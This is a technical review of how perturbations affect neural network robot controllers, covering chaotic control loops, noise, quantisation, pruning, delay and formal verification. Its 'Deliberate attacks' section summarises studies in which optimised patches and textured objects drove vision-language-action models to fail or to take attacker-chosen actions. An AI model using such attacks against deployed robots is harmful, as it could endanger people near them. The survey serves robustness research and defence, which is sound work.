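The new reward is 1 at the target, 0.5 at a distance of 0.42 and 0.15 at a distance of 1, and it depends on every observed variable. The original reward for humanoid walking constrains only the height, angle and speed of the torso, so the positions of the arms and legs can diverge between runs without lowering the reward.

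Young and Pugeault tested GIFT with SAC and with PPO, another common algorithm, again using three seeds. These are the average maximal exponents.

| Task | SAC | SAC with GIFT | PPO | PPO with GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| Walker run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
| Humanoid stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
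| Humanoid walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
| Humanoid run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

The improvement is large for SAC. On humanoid walking, the exponent fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034, and the return rose slightly, from 920 to 940. A deviation of 0.0001 reaches about 1 within 50 steps at the old rate, but only 0.003 over a whole run of 1,000 steps at the new rate.

The PPO exponents fell by a factor of 3.2 at most, although the paper describes the reduction as roughly tenfold for both algorithms. In the walker's walking task, the exponent rose from 0.0455 to 0.0526, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

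The PPO results for the humanoid are also hard to interpret, because a low exponent is desirable only if the robot also performs its task. Before fine-tuning, these policies earned returns of 84, 28 and 12 out of 1,000 for standing, walking and running, and afterwards they earned 13, 4 and 8. A humanoid that has collapsed could have a very low exponent, just as the plants with no control had exponents of zero.

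None of the exponents became negative. A negative exponent may be unrealistic for a walking robot, because even a perfectly regular gait has an exponent of about zero. If two walkers start a centimetre apart on flat ground and neither policy reads its position, they stay a centimetre apart. A value of 0.0034 may therefore be close to the best achievable, but the measurements don't show that the gap eventually stops growing.

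Young and Pugeault warn that GIFT may converge poorly from starting states far from its reference, and that the reference, which is the best-scoring run, may pass through states that are inherently hard to stabilise. GIFT may also work less well when the observations leave out part of the state. They measured Lyapunov exponents and returns but did not test sensor noise or larger pushes.

### Why chaos makes training harder

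A small change in a policy's weights acts like a small action error at every step, so a chaotic control loop can also magnify the effects of training updates. Whether this affects the return depends on how much weight training gives to future rewards. Most algorithms multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one.

Suppose that a change of size δ in the weights makes the trajectories separate like δe^(λt), with λ for the maximal exponent. The effect on the return is then at most a constant times

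δ × Σ (γe^λ)ᵗ.

This sum is finite if γe^λ < 1, or equivalently if λ < −ln γ, which is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. The return then changes at most in proportion to δ, and training can improve the policy by following the gradient.

Above the threshold the sum diverges, but the trajectories can't separate further than the bounded region allows. They reach that limit after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps, and by then the discount has shrunk the weight of all later rewards to

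γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ) = δ^α, where α = −ln(γ)/λ.

*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) proves that the change in the return is then at most of order δ^α. Because α is below one, this bound allows the return to be so jagged that it has no slope. With λ = 0.19 and γ = 0.99, α is 0.053. A change of 0.0001 in the weights could then alter the return by about 60 percent of the largest possible amount, and a change a million times smaller by about 30 percent. A plot of the return against the weights can be a fractal, with new peaks and valleys at every magnification.

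The theorem bounds how jagged the return can be, but it doesn't prove that every chaotic loop reaches that bound. If the reward is the same in every state, the return is flat however chaotic the loop is. If runs have a fixed length and the plant is smooth, the return is smooth too, although it can be too steep for training to follow. A sharp edge can also occur without chaos. Wang and colleagues give the example of a loop that multiplies its state by a constant above one until it hits a limit. Its cost has an infinitely steep edge at the balance point, because a run that starts at exactly zero stays there and any other run goes to the limit.

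Wang and colleagues tested for jaggedness by sampling many sets of weights around a chosen policy and measuring how fast the variance of the return shrank as the samples moved closer together. If the return is smooth, halving the spread of the weights should cut the variance to a quarter, and a simulated pendulum matched this almost exactly. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link arm with one motor, they estimated α at 0.43 with γ = 0.9. For a hopping robot, the return along the tested direction was nearly a straight line with γ = 0.8 but very jagged with γ = 0.99. These policies had random weights, so the results describe landscapes that training may encounter rather than the policies it ends with.

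All six SAC policies in the GIFT experiments started with exponents well above the 0.01 threshold, and fine-tuning brought five of them below it. With the 2024 regulariser, the exponent fell below the threshold only for the point mass.

Training can work even when the return is this jagged. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) attributes this to the random actions that many algorithms use during training. Adding Gaussian noise to an action averages the return over nearby actions, which removes fine ripples and keeps broad slopes. Noise with standard deviation σ multiplies a ripple sin(ka) in the action a by e^(−k²σ²/2). With σ = 0.1, the ripple sin(50a) almost vanishes, while sin(5a) keeps 88 percent of its height.

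The noise also changes the optimization problem. The landscape stays jagged if there is too little noise, but too much can smooth away a narrow peak where the best policy sits, as Wang and colleagues found for quadrotors. Engineers normally switch the noise off when the policy is in use, which returns it to the original landscape, where a small change can still have a large effect.

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how much a single training update can change a policy's return. They took 600 policies from different stages of training with SAC, TD3 and PPO, made 1,000 variants of each by applying one further update with different data each time, and ran every variant. Policies with the same average return differed greatly in how often an update sharply reduced it. For some, up to roughly 10 percent of updates cut the return to less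 than half of its most common value. One hopping policy leaned into a fast, curved gait and failed often, while another with a similar return hopped upright, sometimes more slowly, and was very steady.

A failing variant typically earned reward almost as fast as a successful one until a single misstep. The walker then fell, and the cheetah got stuck in a position that earned little, though the cheetah sometimes recovered. Rahn and colleagues didn't measure Lyapunov exponents, so chaos is a plausible but undemonstrated cause of these failures. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) changed how PPO learns, which reduced the spread of returns after an update by 75 percent for a walker but widened it for the cheetah.

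### Does chaos mean failure?

A walking robot can vary the timing of its steps and stay upright. If one run has the left foot forward when the other has the right foot forward, the two states are far apart, but neither robot is about to fall. Young and Pugeault found similar cases when they applied the exponent calculation to the reward instead of the state. Dreamer V3 had negative exponents on the three simple tasks, meaning its rewards converged even though its states diverged. In Ramesh and Ravindran's experiments, SAC solved all four systems with positive exponents.

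Chaotic systems can also be predictable on average. Rudd-Jones and colleagues illustrate this with the logistic map, a one-line formula that produces chaos. Two runs from nearly the same start soon become unrelated, but over a long time both spend the same fraction of their time in any given range of values. A chaotic walker might likewise have a steady average speed and rate of falls, even if nobody can predict where its feet will be in ten seconds.

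Rapid separation of nearby trajectories can be part of safe behaviour. For example, two robots that start close together may pass an obstacle on opposite sides and end up far apart, with both staying safe. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) map the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which measures this separation over a fixed number of steps, across starting states. They expect high values along the edges of obstacles, where a good policy steers away, and treat a high average there as a sign of a wide safety margin.

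Research on human walking uses two measures of stability for a similar reason. Local stability describes how small deviations grow from moment to moment, and orbital stability describes whether the body returns to its regular cycle from one stride to the next (*Effects of an attention demanding task on dynamic stability during treadmill walking*). *Lower Local Dynamic Stability and Invariable Orbital Stability* found that when people walked faster, their muscle activity became less stable locally but no less stable from stride to stride. A review, *Quantifying Dynamic Balance in Young, Elderly and Parkinson's Individuals*, could not determine whether low local stability in elderly people causes falls or results from them. The parallel with robots is imperfect because the two measures should agree in a system without randomness, so some of the local divergence in human data may come from noise,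 which the simulated walkers didn't have.

Young and Pugeault reply that good average performance is not enough when the worst case matters. They pushed a SAC walker once per run and varied only the size of the push. Some sizes led to far lower returns than others, although the policy performed well on average. An attacker who can alter the observations could search for the most harmful changes. In a chaotic control loop, one safe run is also weak evidence that the next will be safe, even if the two start almost identically.

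A chaotic control loop can be safe on its own and still fail after one small action error. For example, if a pole's tilt in degrees follows x(t+1) = 1 − 2x(t)², the loop is chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2, or about 0.69. But a tilt that starts between −1 and 1 degree stays in that range, so the loop is safe if the pole only fails beyond 2.5 degrees in either direction. An action error of 0.01 when the tilt is zero makes the next tilt 1.01 instead of 1. The following tilts are −1.04, −1.16, −1.71 and −4.85, which is past the limit. The same error at x = 0.5 is harmless, because the next tilt is 0.51 instead of 0.5, which is still within the safe range. A chaotic trajectory typically comes close to every state in its region eventually, including the states where an error does the most damage.

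The exponent is 0.69 whether the boundary is at 2.5 degrees or 0.5 degrees, so we can't tell from it whether the loop is safe. Safety depends on how close the trajectories come to the boundary and whether the errors can push them across it.

Some evidence links chaos to falls in practice. Young and Pugeault report that the humanoid often fell under the original SAC policies, and that GIFT raised its return by an average of 9 percent across the three humanoid tasks. They attribute the gain to greater stability. But fine-tuning changed the whole gait, so the humanoid may also have fallen less for other reasons, such as a more upright posture.

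For a chaotic control loop without a proven invariant set, an engineer has to estimate the failure rate from many runs. If 3,000 independent runs contain no failures, the rate is below about 1 in 1,000 runs with 95 percent confidence, but only for starting states and disturbances like those in the test.

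## Which perturbations does a deployed controller meet, and how much harm do they do?

A deployed policy reads imperfect sensors, runs on limited hardware and drives imperfect motors. The action that reaches the plant is therefore

u(t) = π̂(x(t−d) + η(t)) + δ(t),

where η is the error in the readings, π̂ is the network as the chip actually computes it, d is the delay in steps and δ is the motor's own error. Subtracting the intended action π(x(t)) gives the action error, which puts all these sources on one scale. Here are some invented sizes for the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) under the policy u = −0.3x.

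| Source | Example | Action error |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Reading off by 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Rounding | Output rounded to 256 levels between −1 and 1 | At most 0.004 |
| Motor | Delivers 0.02 too much | 0.02 |
| Delay | Reading three steps old while the state moves 0.1 a step | 0.09 |

### Noise in sensors and motors

Much of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied 17 perturbations to π0, a VLA whose name is unrelated to the symbol π for a policy. Each component of π0's action lies between −1 and 1.

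| Perturbation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 96.0% |
| Random error of up to 0.04 in every action | 63.5% |
| Constant error of 0.03 in every action | 23.0% |
| 5% chance that an action component jumps to an extreme value | 52.7% |
| Push of 200 newtons for about five steps, every 40 to 50 steps | 37.1% |
| 10% of pixels stuck at black or white | 20.8% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% |

The constant error did far more harm than the random one, although the random error was sometimes larger. Random errors mostly cancel, as in the earlier scalar example. Over 100 steps without correction, random errors of up to 0.04 typically add up to only 0.23, while a constant error of 0.03 adds up to 3. Worn motors and badly calibrated joints produce constant errors.

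Guo and colleagues also disturbed a real robot arm. They altered its motor calibration, interfered with its data cable, corrupted its camera images, changed the lighting and garbled its instructions. After fine-tuning on 25 demonstrations, π0 picked up a bowl in every undisturbed run but in only 37.5 percent of the disturbed ones. With 100 demonstrations, it succeeded in 65 percent of the disturbed runs. When the motor signals were faulty, the gripper often missed the bowl and occasionally knocked it over.

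The paper offers only shaky support for its conclusion that VLAs tolerate errors in their actions less well than errors in their inputs. In one test, action noise of 0.05 cut π0's success to 52.4 percent and noise of 0.1 made it fail completely. Elsewhere in the paper, Gaussian action noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 left 31.4 percent success, and the two results are hard to reconcile. The comparison between actions and inputs also treats 5 percent of an action's range as equivalent to 5 percent of a pixel's range, though there is no particular reason why it should be.

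*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, found a different ranking. It tested seven VLAs under 22 perturbations at three strengths, with 200 runs per setting. On average, the models kept a larger share of their success under action perturbations than under perturbed images, instructions or readings of the robot's own body. The success rates below, in percent, are for π0.5, a successor to π0.

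| Perturbation (mild, medium, strong) | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden part of the image (10, 20, 40%) | 62.0 | 45.0 | 21.5 |
| Noise in the gripper's reported position (1, 3, 5 cm) and angle (5, 10, 15°) | 68.5 | 48.0 | 31.0 |
| Noise in the reported joint angles (0.01, 0.03, 0.05 radians) | 76.0 | 74.0 | 72.5 |
| Gaussian action noise (0.01, 0.05, 0.1) | 73.0 | 73.5 | 68.5 |
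| Dropped actions (5, 10, 20%) | 73.5 | 76.5 | 72.5 |
| Delayed actions (1, 3, 5 steps) | 72.5 | 63.5 | 35.0 |

π0.5 succeeded in 97 percent of runs without perturbations, but in at most 76 percent under the mildest setting of each perturbation. The mildest image compression lowered success by over 20 points, which seems implausibly large for a slight loss of image quality. Adding one irrelevant object to the scene also lowered success by more than 20 points, while adding five lowered it by only 4. Something besides the perturbation probably differed between the clean and perturbed runs. Comparing the mild and strong settings of a single perturbation avoids this problem. By that measure, delay, hidden image areas and errors in the gripper's reported position substantially reduced success, while action noise of up to 0.1 had little effect.

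The same perturbation also affected the models differently. Under strong motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 2 percent of runs and TBD-VLA in 64.5 percent. When zeros replaced all readings of the robot's own body, TBD-VLA almost always failed, but π0.5 still succeeded in 70.5 percent of runs. A badly wrong gripper position therefore harmed π0.5 more than having no body readings at all.

Another variant of the benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), found VLAs most vulnerable to changes in the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. A moved camera resembles a constant action error in that it shifts every image the same way throughout the run.

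### Deliberate attacks

Random noise rarely hits a policy where it is weakest, whereas an attacker looks for exactly that. Researchers use two models of an attacker.

In the observation model, the adversary replaces the reading x(t) with some x̂(t) that satisfies

‖x̂(t) − x(t)‖ ≤ ε,

and the policy applies π(x̂(t)). The plant's true state stays as it was. In the action model, the adversary adds an error of limited size to the action itself or, in another version, replaces the whole action with some small probability.

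A policy with Lipschitz constant L turns an observation attack of size ε into an action error of at most Lε, so a loop that tolerates every action error of that size also tolerates the observation attack. Tolerating observation attacks doesn't guarantee tolerating action attacks, because an observation attack can only produce actions that the policy would choose for some nearby reading. For example, a policy that always outputs zero is immune to observation attacks, but an action attack affects it as much as any other policy.

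The gap between the effects of random and worst-case errors widens with the number of inputs. Suppose an action is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and every pixel may change by 0.01. If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the action typically changes by √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01. An attacker who matches the sign of every change to the sign of its weight changes the action by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which is a hundred times as much. We therefore learn little from random-noise tests about how well a camera-based policy resists attack.

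The first attacks on neural policies date from 2017. Researchers already knew that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture could make image classifiers err. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that the same kind of change, too small to interfere with human perception, sharply reduced the performance of policies trained by reinforcement learning. This happened for every task and training algorithm tested, including cases where the attacker couldn't see inside the network. A concurrent study, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), also fooled policies with very small changes. Young and Pugeault recount that work from the same year found an attacker can succeed by altering only some observations, at moments when the choice of action matters most, much as the pole's 0.1-degree error mattered only near the edge of its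 region of attraction.

Recent attacks on robots often place a visible object in the camera's view. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, tested a sphere with a specially designed surface texture in simulation and on real robots. It reduced the average success of two vision-language-action models (VLAs), π0 and RDT, by 31.2 to 39.9 percent. In complex scenes, success fell to almost zero.

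*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested printed patches against OpenVLA. The model failed in 23.5 percent of LIBERO runs without a patch and in 39.5 percent with an unoptimised patch, which served as a control. An optimised patch raised the failure rate to 100 percent when the attacker had full access to the model and to 86 percent without it. Blocking part of the view therefore explains only a small part of the harm. On a real arm, the printed patch made the robot take an action the attacker had chosen and keep to it until someone removed the patch.

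The largest set of real-robot trials among these attack studies comes from *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026). The attacker had partial access to the model and saw only the beginning of each run. In 50 trials per condition, a patch cut the success rate from 72 to 12 percent for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58 to 8 percent for moving a toy from one bowl to another.

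Patches and textured objects change a few pixels a lot, while the small-ball model of observation attacks allows each pixel to change only slightly. The altered image may therefore lie far outside any ball for which a guarantee holds, so a policy certified against tiny changes to its readings could still be vulnerable to a sticker on the table.

### How rounding can break a safety proof

Proofs about controllers usually assume exact real numbers, but a chip rounds each number to a fixed number of bits. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows how a correct proof can then fail to guarantee safety. Suppose a robot is at distance p from a wall and can only move forward. At each step it picks a speed v, and its distance becomes p − v. Any speed between 0 and p is provably safe, because the distance never falls below zero.

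At p = 0, however, the only safe speed is exactly zero. If rounding turns 0 into 0.000001, the robot hits the wall. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because the robot can't back up and a tiny forward error at every step eventually uses up any buffer.

Letting the robot reverse does solve it. Consider one of the paper's controllers,

v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10).

At the wall, the controller commands a speed of −0.5, which moves the robot away. If the sensor reads 0.25 too high, the controller commands −0.256 instead. If the motor then adds 0.25 to that speed, the result is −0.006, and the robot still doesn't move towards the wall. Teuber and colleagues prove that this controller keeps the robot safe forever with errors of up to 0.25 in both the reading and the speed.

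Their general method treats control as a game between two players. One player, called Demon, chooses the action. The other, Angel, chooses the perturbations and whatever happens in the environment. (Despite the names, Demon is trying to keep the system safe.) Angel can alter the sensor reading before Demon acts and the action afterwards, which covers errors in sensing, computation and actuation. The method has three steps:

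1. Check that Demon can win. In every state that the safety proof covers, at least one permitted action must stay safe whatever Angel does within the error limits. If the robot can only move forward, Demon has no such action at the wall.
2. Check that the neural network plays a winning strategy. Every action it chooses must stay safe under every allowed perturbation.
3. Choose a number format whose rounding error stays within the limit from step 2.

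The analysis starts with a safety proof that assumes exact arithmetic, written in differential dynamic logic, a language for reasoning about programs that control physical systems. The proof shows that each step from a safe state leads to another safe state, so the guarantee holds for any length of time.

A larger error limit allows hardware that uses fewer bits and takes less time. For the robot, a standard 32-bit version had a rounding error of at most 0.0000054 and took 68 clock cycles. Since the proof holds for errors up to 0.25, the researchers could use 17 bits or fewer and cut the time to 30 cycles.

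Teuber and colleagues applied the method to cars and aircraft. In adaptive cruise control, a car must avoid hitting the one ahead without falling too far behind. An earlier proof treated a situation as safe if braking at exactly full strength would still prevent a crash. In a borderline case, slightly weaker braking causes a collision, so this rule did not guarantee safety when braking could be imprecise. After revising the rule to leave a margin, they proved that the existing network, with over 12,000 parameters, is safe even if its commanded acceleration is off by up to 1.0 in the model's units. Allowing for errors increased the network's verification time from 2 minutes to 9. The counterexample showed a flaw in the old rule, but not necessarily in the network, which might never have produced the dangerous borderline actions.

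A second version of the cruise controller chooses among three options, such as full braking. At the boundary between two options, even the smallest rounding error can flip the decision. No number format prevents this, so the proof has to show that flips occur only where both options are safe. The proof succeeded for errors up to 0.01.

In the aircraft case, the system advises pilots how to change their vertical motion to avoid a collision. Earlier work had found the full set of networks unsafe but had proved two of them safe in exact arithmetic: the one used when the current advice is "do not climb" and the one used when it is "do not descend". Both proofs still held when errors stayed within a small limit. Meeting that limit required 42 bits per number if every number used the same precision.

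All these guarantees apply to a mathematical model of the car or aircraft, and they depend on an existing safety proof. A failed check in the first step can be a false alarm, because a different proof might exclude the state that caused the failure.

### Quantised and pruned networks

Engineers often go further and quantise a network, which means storing its numbers with only a few bits. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, trained policies for five simulated robots with the rounding in place, so that training could compensate for it. They counted a quantised policy as a match if its average return was within one standard deviation of the full-precision average. With two or three bits for each weight and internal signal, which allow only four or eight different values, the policies matched full precision on every task.

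Sensor readings needed more precision. The simulated cheetah needed 8 bits per reading, while the other four robots needed 3 to 6. Coarse readings give the network identical inputs for similar states, and later layers can't recover the lost detail.

Kresse and Lampert then added random noise to the readings, with a standard deviation of up to half of each reading's normal variation. At the higher noise levels, the quantised policies matched or beat the full-precision ones on all five tasks. The suggested reason is that rounding often removes small changes in a reading, while changes that cross a rounding boundary cause a jump. To do well despite these jumps, the policy has to behave similarly on both sides of the boundary.

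That explanation is plausible but untested. Some of the quantised networks were also much smaller: the one for the hopping robot had layers of 16 units instead of 256, so its size might explain some of the robustness. The study measured return, not falls. It also doesn't show that rounding a network after training is harmless, because these networks were trained with rounding applied.

An equilibrium network computes its output by repeating the same calculation until the result settles, and a formula gives the amount of rounding that is safe for this computation. A one-number version repeats z = wz + x. With w = 0.8, it settles at z = 5x. If rounding changes w to 0.9, it settles at 10x, and if w becomes 1, it never settles for any nonzero x. The margin m = 1 − w measures the distance from this failure.

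Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, prove the general version for a matrix of weights W. If rounding changes the matrix by ΔW and ‖ΔW‖ is less than m, the calculation still settles on a unique result z̃, and

‖z̃ − z‖/‖z‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖/(m − ‖ΔW‖).

In the one-number example, a change of 0.1 and a margin of 0.2 give a bound of 100 percent, which exactly matches the actual change from 5x to 10x. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits had a margin of 0.227. Rounding its weights to 8 bits changed them by 0.035, which gave a bound of 18 percent, although the actual change was much smaller. The calculation converged with 5 or more bits but diverged with 3 or 4. When the network was trained with the rounding in place, the calculation also converged with 4 bits.

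Equilibrium networks are attractive as controllers because they can have stability guarantees. But the digit network did not control a system, and a network's calculation can converge and still produce an action that destabilises the system it controls.

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing weights. Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, bounds the resulting action error. If pruning changes the weights of layer k by δW, then

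action error ≤ C(x) × ‖δW‖,

where C(x) depends on the size of the input, the biases and the norms of the other layers. With no biases, an input of size 1 and three layers of norm 2, a change of 0.1 in one layer moves the action by at most 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. With ten such layers the bound is 51, which is useless for an action between −1 and 1.

When pruning affects several layers, the paper adds up their separate bounds. The total can be too low if the pruning method also adjusts the remaining weights. For example, raising the weights in two single-weight layers from 1 to 1.1 changes the output by 0.21 for an input of 1, but the separate bounds add up to 0.2. Shamrai notes that the result covers a single action, not the safety of a whole trajectory. The result also limits only the size of the error, but the slope of the error can also destabilise a loop.

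Success on standard tasks does not show that a pruned VLA will perform as well as the original under changed conditions. In *SPAR* (2026), one pruned and retrained model nearly matched the original on standard LIBERO. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the cameras, lighting and starting positions, it succeeded in 78.2 percent of runs, compared with 84.5 percent for the original. The smallest pruned model succeeded in 56.8 percent.

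The harm from pruning depends heavily on which weights are removed. *AutoPruner* (2026) deleted eight layers from OpenVLA-OFT in two ways. Without retraining, the success rate was 85.8 percent after removing the layers with the least influence on the action, and 13.8 percent after removing eight consecutive layers. Retraining can recover much of the loss and can even change which choice is better.

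### Delay and irregular sampling

If a policy acts on a reading that is d steps old, its action error is the difference between the action for the old state and the action for the current one. Let v be the furthest the state moves in one step. Then

‖π(x(t−d)) − π(x(t))‖ ≤ L‖x(t−d) − x(t)‖ ≤ L × d × v.

The bound on the error from delay is proportional to the system's speed, so a system at rest has no such error. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the controller of a car travelling at 10 metres per second steers using a position 1 metre behind the car. At 30 metres per second, that position is 3 metres behind.

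Delay alone can destabilise a loop. For the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), the table gives the longest constant delay at which the loop stays stable.

| Policy | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| u = −0.11x | 9 steps |
| u = −0.3x | 4 steps |
| u = −1.1x | 0 steps |

The most sensitive of these policies tolerated a constant measurement error best, but a single step of delay makes its control loop unstable. It responds so strongly to the old state that it overshoots, and its next correction is also late.

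The acceptable delay depends on the machine. Kresse and Lampert cite limits of about 100 milliseconds for self-driving at modest speeds, a few milliseconds for the fast inner loops of robot arms and quadcopters, and 0.1 milliseconds for controlling plasma in a fusion reactor. These limits cover sensing and actuation as well as the network's computation. Their quantised policies ran in microseconds on a small chip.

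VLAs are much slower. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), one pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while a robot's joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. The robot therefore executes one action chunk while the network computes the next. If something bumps the arm in the middle of a chunk, only the low-level motor controllers respond, and they hold the planned positions even if those positions no longer make sense.

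In this arrangement, every action is based on an observation at least d steps old (*Leave No Observation Behind*, 2025). If the robot executes e actions from each chunk, the last is based on an observation d + e − 1 steps old. With a delay of 6 steps, 10 actions per chunk and 50 steps a second, the observations are 120 to 300 milliseconds old.

A policy can work well with old observations. The delayed policies that Lazzati and colleagues tested did so because training had taught them which action the expert would take several steps later. Delay does harm when the robot applies an action at a different moment from the one the network planned it for, or when the state has changed in a way the network couldn't predict. *FutureRTC* (2026) confirms the role of outdated information, because a policy given the observation and state from the moment of execution had the same success rate at every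 delay. A real robot can't observe the future, so the paper's method predicts it, which adds 3 to 4 milliseconds of computing time.

Added delay has also contributed to failures on real hardware. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) tested one standard way of joining action chunks, which averages their overlapping predictions. With 100 or 200 milliseconds of extra delay, the robot using this method oscillated so strongly that its protective stop shut it down. The paper's own method of joining chunks kept running under the same delays, so delay alone didn't cause the shutdowns.

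In the *LIBERO-MOR* tests, all seven VLAs got worse as the delay grew, and delay harmed every model more than dropped actions did. A plausible reason is that a dropped action makes the arm pause for one step, after which the policy can catch up, while a constant delay affects every step.

Irregular sampling means that the time between readings varies. Some systems do this on purpose to save energy or network capacity. Between readings, the controller holds its last action while the plant moves on. If the plant above holds the action u = −0.3x for n steps, the state is multiplied by

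3 − 2 × 1.1ⁿ

from one reading to the next. This is 0.8 for n = 1, −0.9 for n = 7 and −1.3 for n = 8, so the loop is stable with any mixture of gaps up to seven steps. In systems with several state variables, a mixture of gaps can destabilise the loop even if each gap would be fine on its own.

In *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) study controllers that receive state readings at irregular times. In one version, a trigger monitors the state and sends a new reading when the change since the last transmission is too large relative to the distance from the target. In the other, the system calculates the next transmission time in advance. They derive conditions under which the loop is stable, and choose the trigger settings to enlarge the proven part of the region of attraction. They demonstrated both versions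 only on a simulated pendulum. The proof assumes that each reading arrives when the trigger requires it, so it doesn't cover a communication network that loses messages.

### Which sources have caused failures?

The evidence is uneven across perturbations, partly because it is easier to test a patch on a table than a rounding error that matters once in a million hours.

| Source | Harm in experiments | What the theory covers |
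|---|---|---|
| Sensor and motor noise | Missed grasps on a real arm | Deviation of at most δ/(1 − ρ) in a contracting loop |
| Attacks on observations | Success down to 8% and 12% on real robots | Small changes to readings, not patches |
| Rounding | Lower return for a simulated cheetah below about 6 bits | Safety of cruise control and two aircraft networks, in models |
| Pruning | Success down to 13.8% in simulation | Error in a single action |
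| Delay | Oscillation and a protective stop on a real robot | Action error that grows with speed |
| Irregular sampling | Little harm from dropped actions in simulation | Stability of a simulated pendulum |

Most of the experiments count failed tasks rather than unsafe ones. An arm can fail by freezing in front of a patch without hurting anyone, or hit something while completing its task. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025), a study of pruned VLAs, counts collisions, joint-limit violations and unsafe movements of objects separately from completed tasks.

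The sources of perturbation also interact, and sometimes one reduces another. A compressed network is less accurate but can be faster. In the example at the start of this section, one step of delay adds an action error of 0.03 when the state moves by 0.1 per step. If compression adds an error of 0.01 but removes that delay, the total error falls while the plant is moving at that rate but rises when it is at rest.

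## How can one prove that the loop tolerates perturbations?

Tests can show that a control loop is unsafe, but no finite number of runs covers every state and every perturbation. Wang and colleagues searched for the most harmful sequence of small disturbances to a neural controller and found weaknesses that exhaustive random simulation had missed. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, trained a network to steer an airship in wind. The network did very well on average, but their analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its state space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

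### Why verifying the network alone is not enough

Tools that verify a network in isolation don't account for the feedback loop. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) points out that these tools check whatever property a designer specifies.

Which property is worth proving depends on the plant. Take the pole x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), and suppose that its tilt must stay between −4 and 4 degrees. At 4 degrees the pole leans out to 4.8, so the action must be −0.8 or lower. At 3 degrees it leans out to 3.6, and any action up to 0.4 will do. If every action may be off by as much as δ, the network has to satisfy

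−4 + δ ≤ 1.2x + u ≤ 4 − δ for every x from −4 to 4.

The policy u = −0.7x, with actions limited to between −1 and 1, meets this condition for δ up to 0.2. If the tilt grew by 30 percent a step instead of 20, the action at 4 degrees would have to be −1.2, which the motor can't deliver, so no network could meet the condition.

### Why no method always works

Determining whether the loop is stable for an arbitrary plant and network is NP-hard, even if the network has a single neuron, according to a 1999 result cited in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025). This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

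With more neurons the problem gets worse. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, considered linear plants controlled by ReLU networks, whose neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Whether such a loop is stable from every starting state is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs. Earlier work had proved this for systems in which each step multiplies the state by a matrix and then clips every variable to between −1 and 1. Korda observed that two ReLU neurons can do the clipping,

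clip(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1,

so an algorithm for neural controllers would also solve the older problem.

If a search for a stability proof succeeds, the loop is stable, but the loop may still be stable if the search fails. Nobody can calculate in advance how large a search would be needed to determine whether it is.

Some narrower questions do have a definite answer. An algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network meets a given one-step condition like the one for the pole, although the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Much of the difficulty lies in finding a set of states, or a Lyapunov function, for which the one-step condition holds. (The small-gain and gradient-bound certificates described earlier avoid most of this work by using only limits on the network's sensitivity, and they reject many good policies as a result.)

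### Replacing neurons by inequalities

A ReLU neuron with input z and output y satisfies

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y(y − z) = 0.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. This description is exact and contains only polynomials, which are much easier to reason about than a function with a kink.

Here is a proof for a loop with one neuron. Let x be a room's temperature above its target, with x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), and let the controller be a cooler that can't heat: u = −0.6y, where y = ReLU(x). Try the Lyapunov function V = x². In one step it drops by

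x² − (0.9x − 0.6y)² = 0.19x² + 1.08xy − 0.36y².

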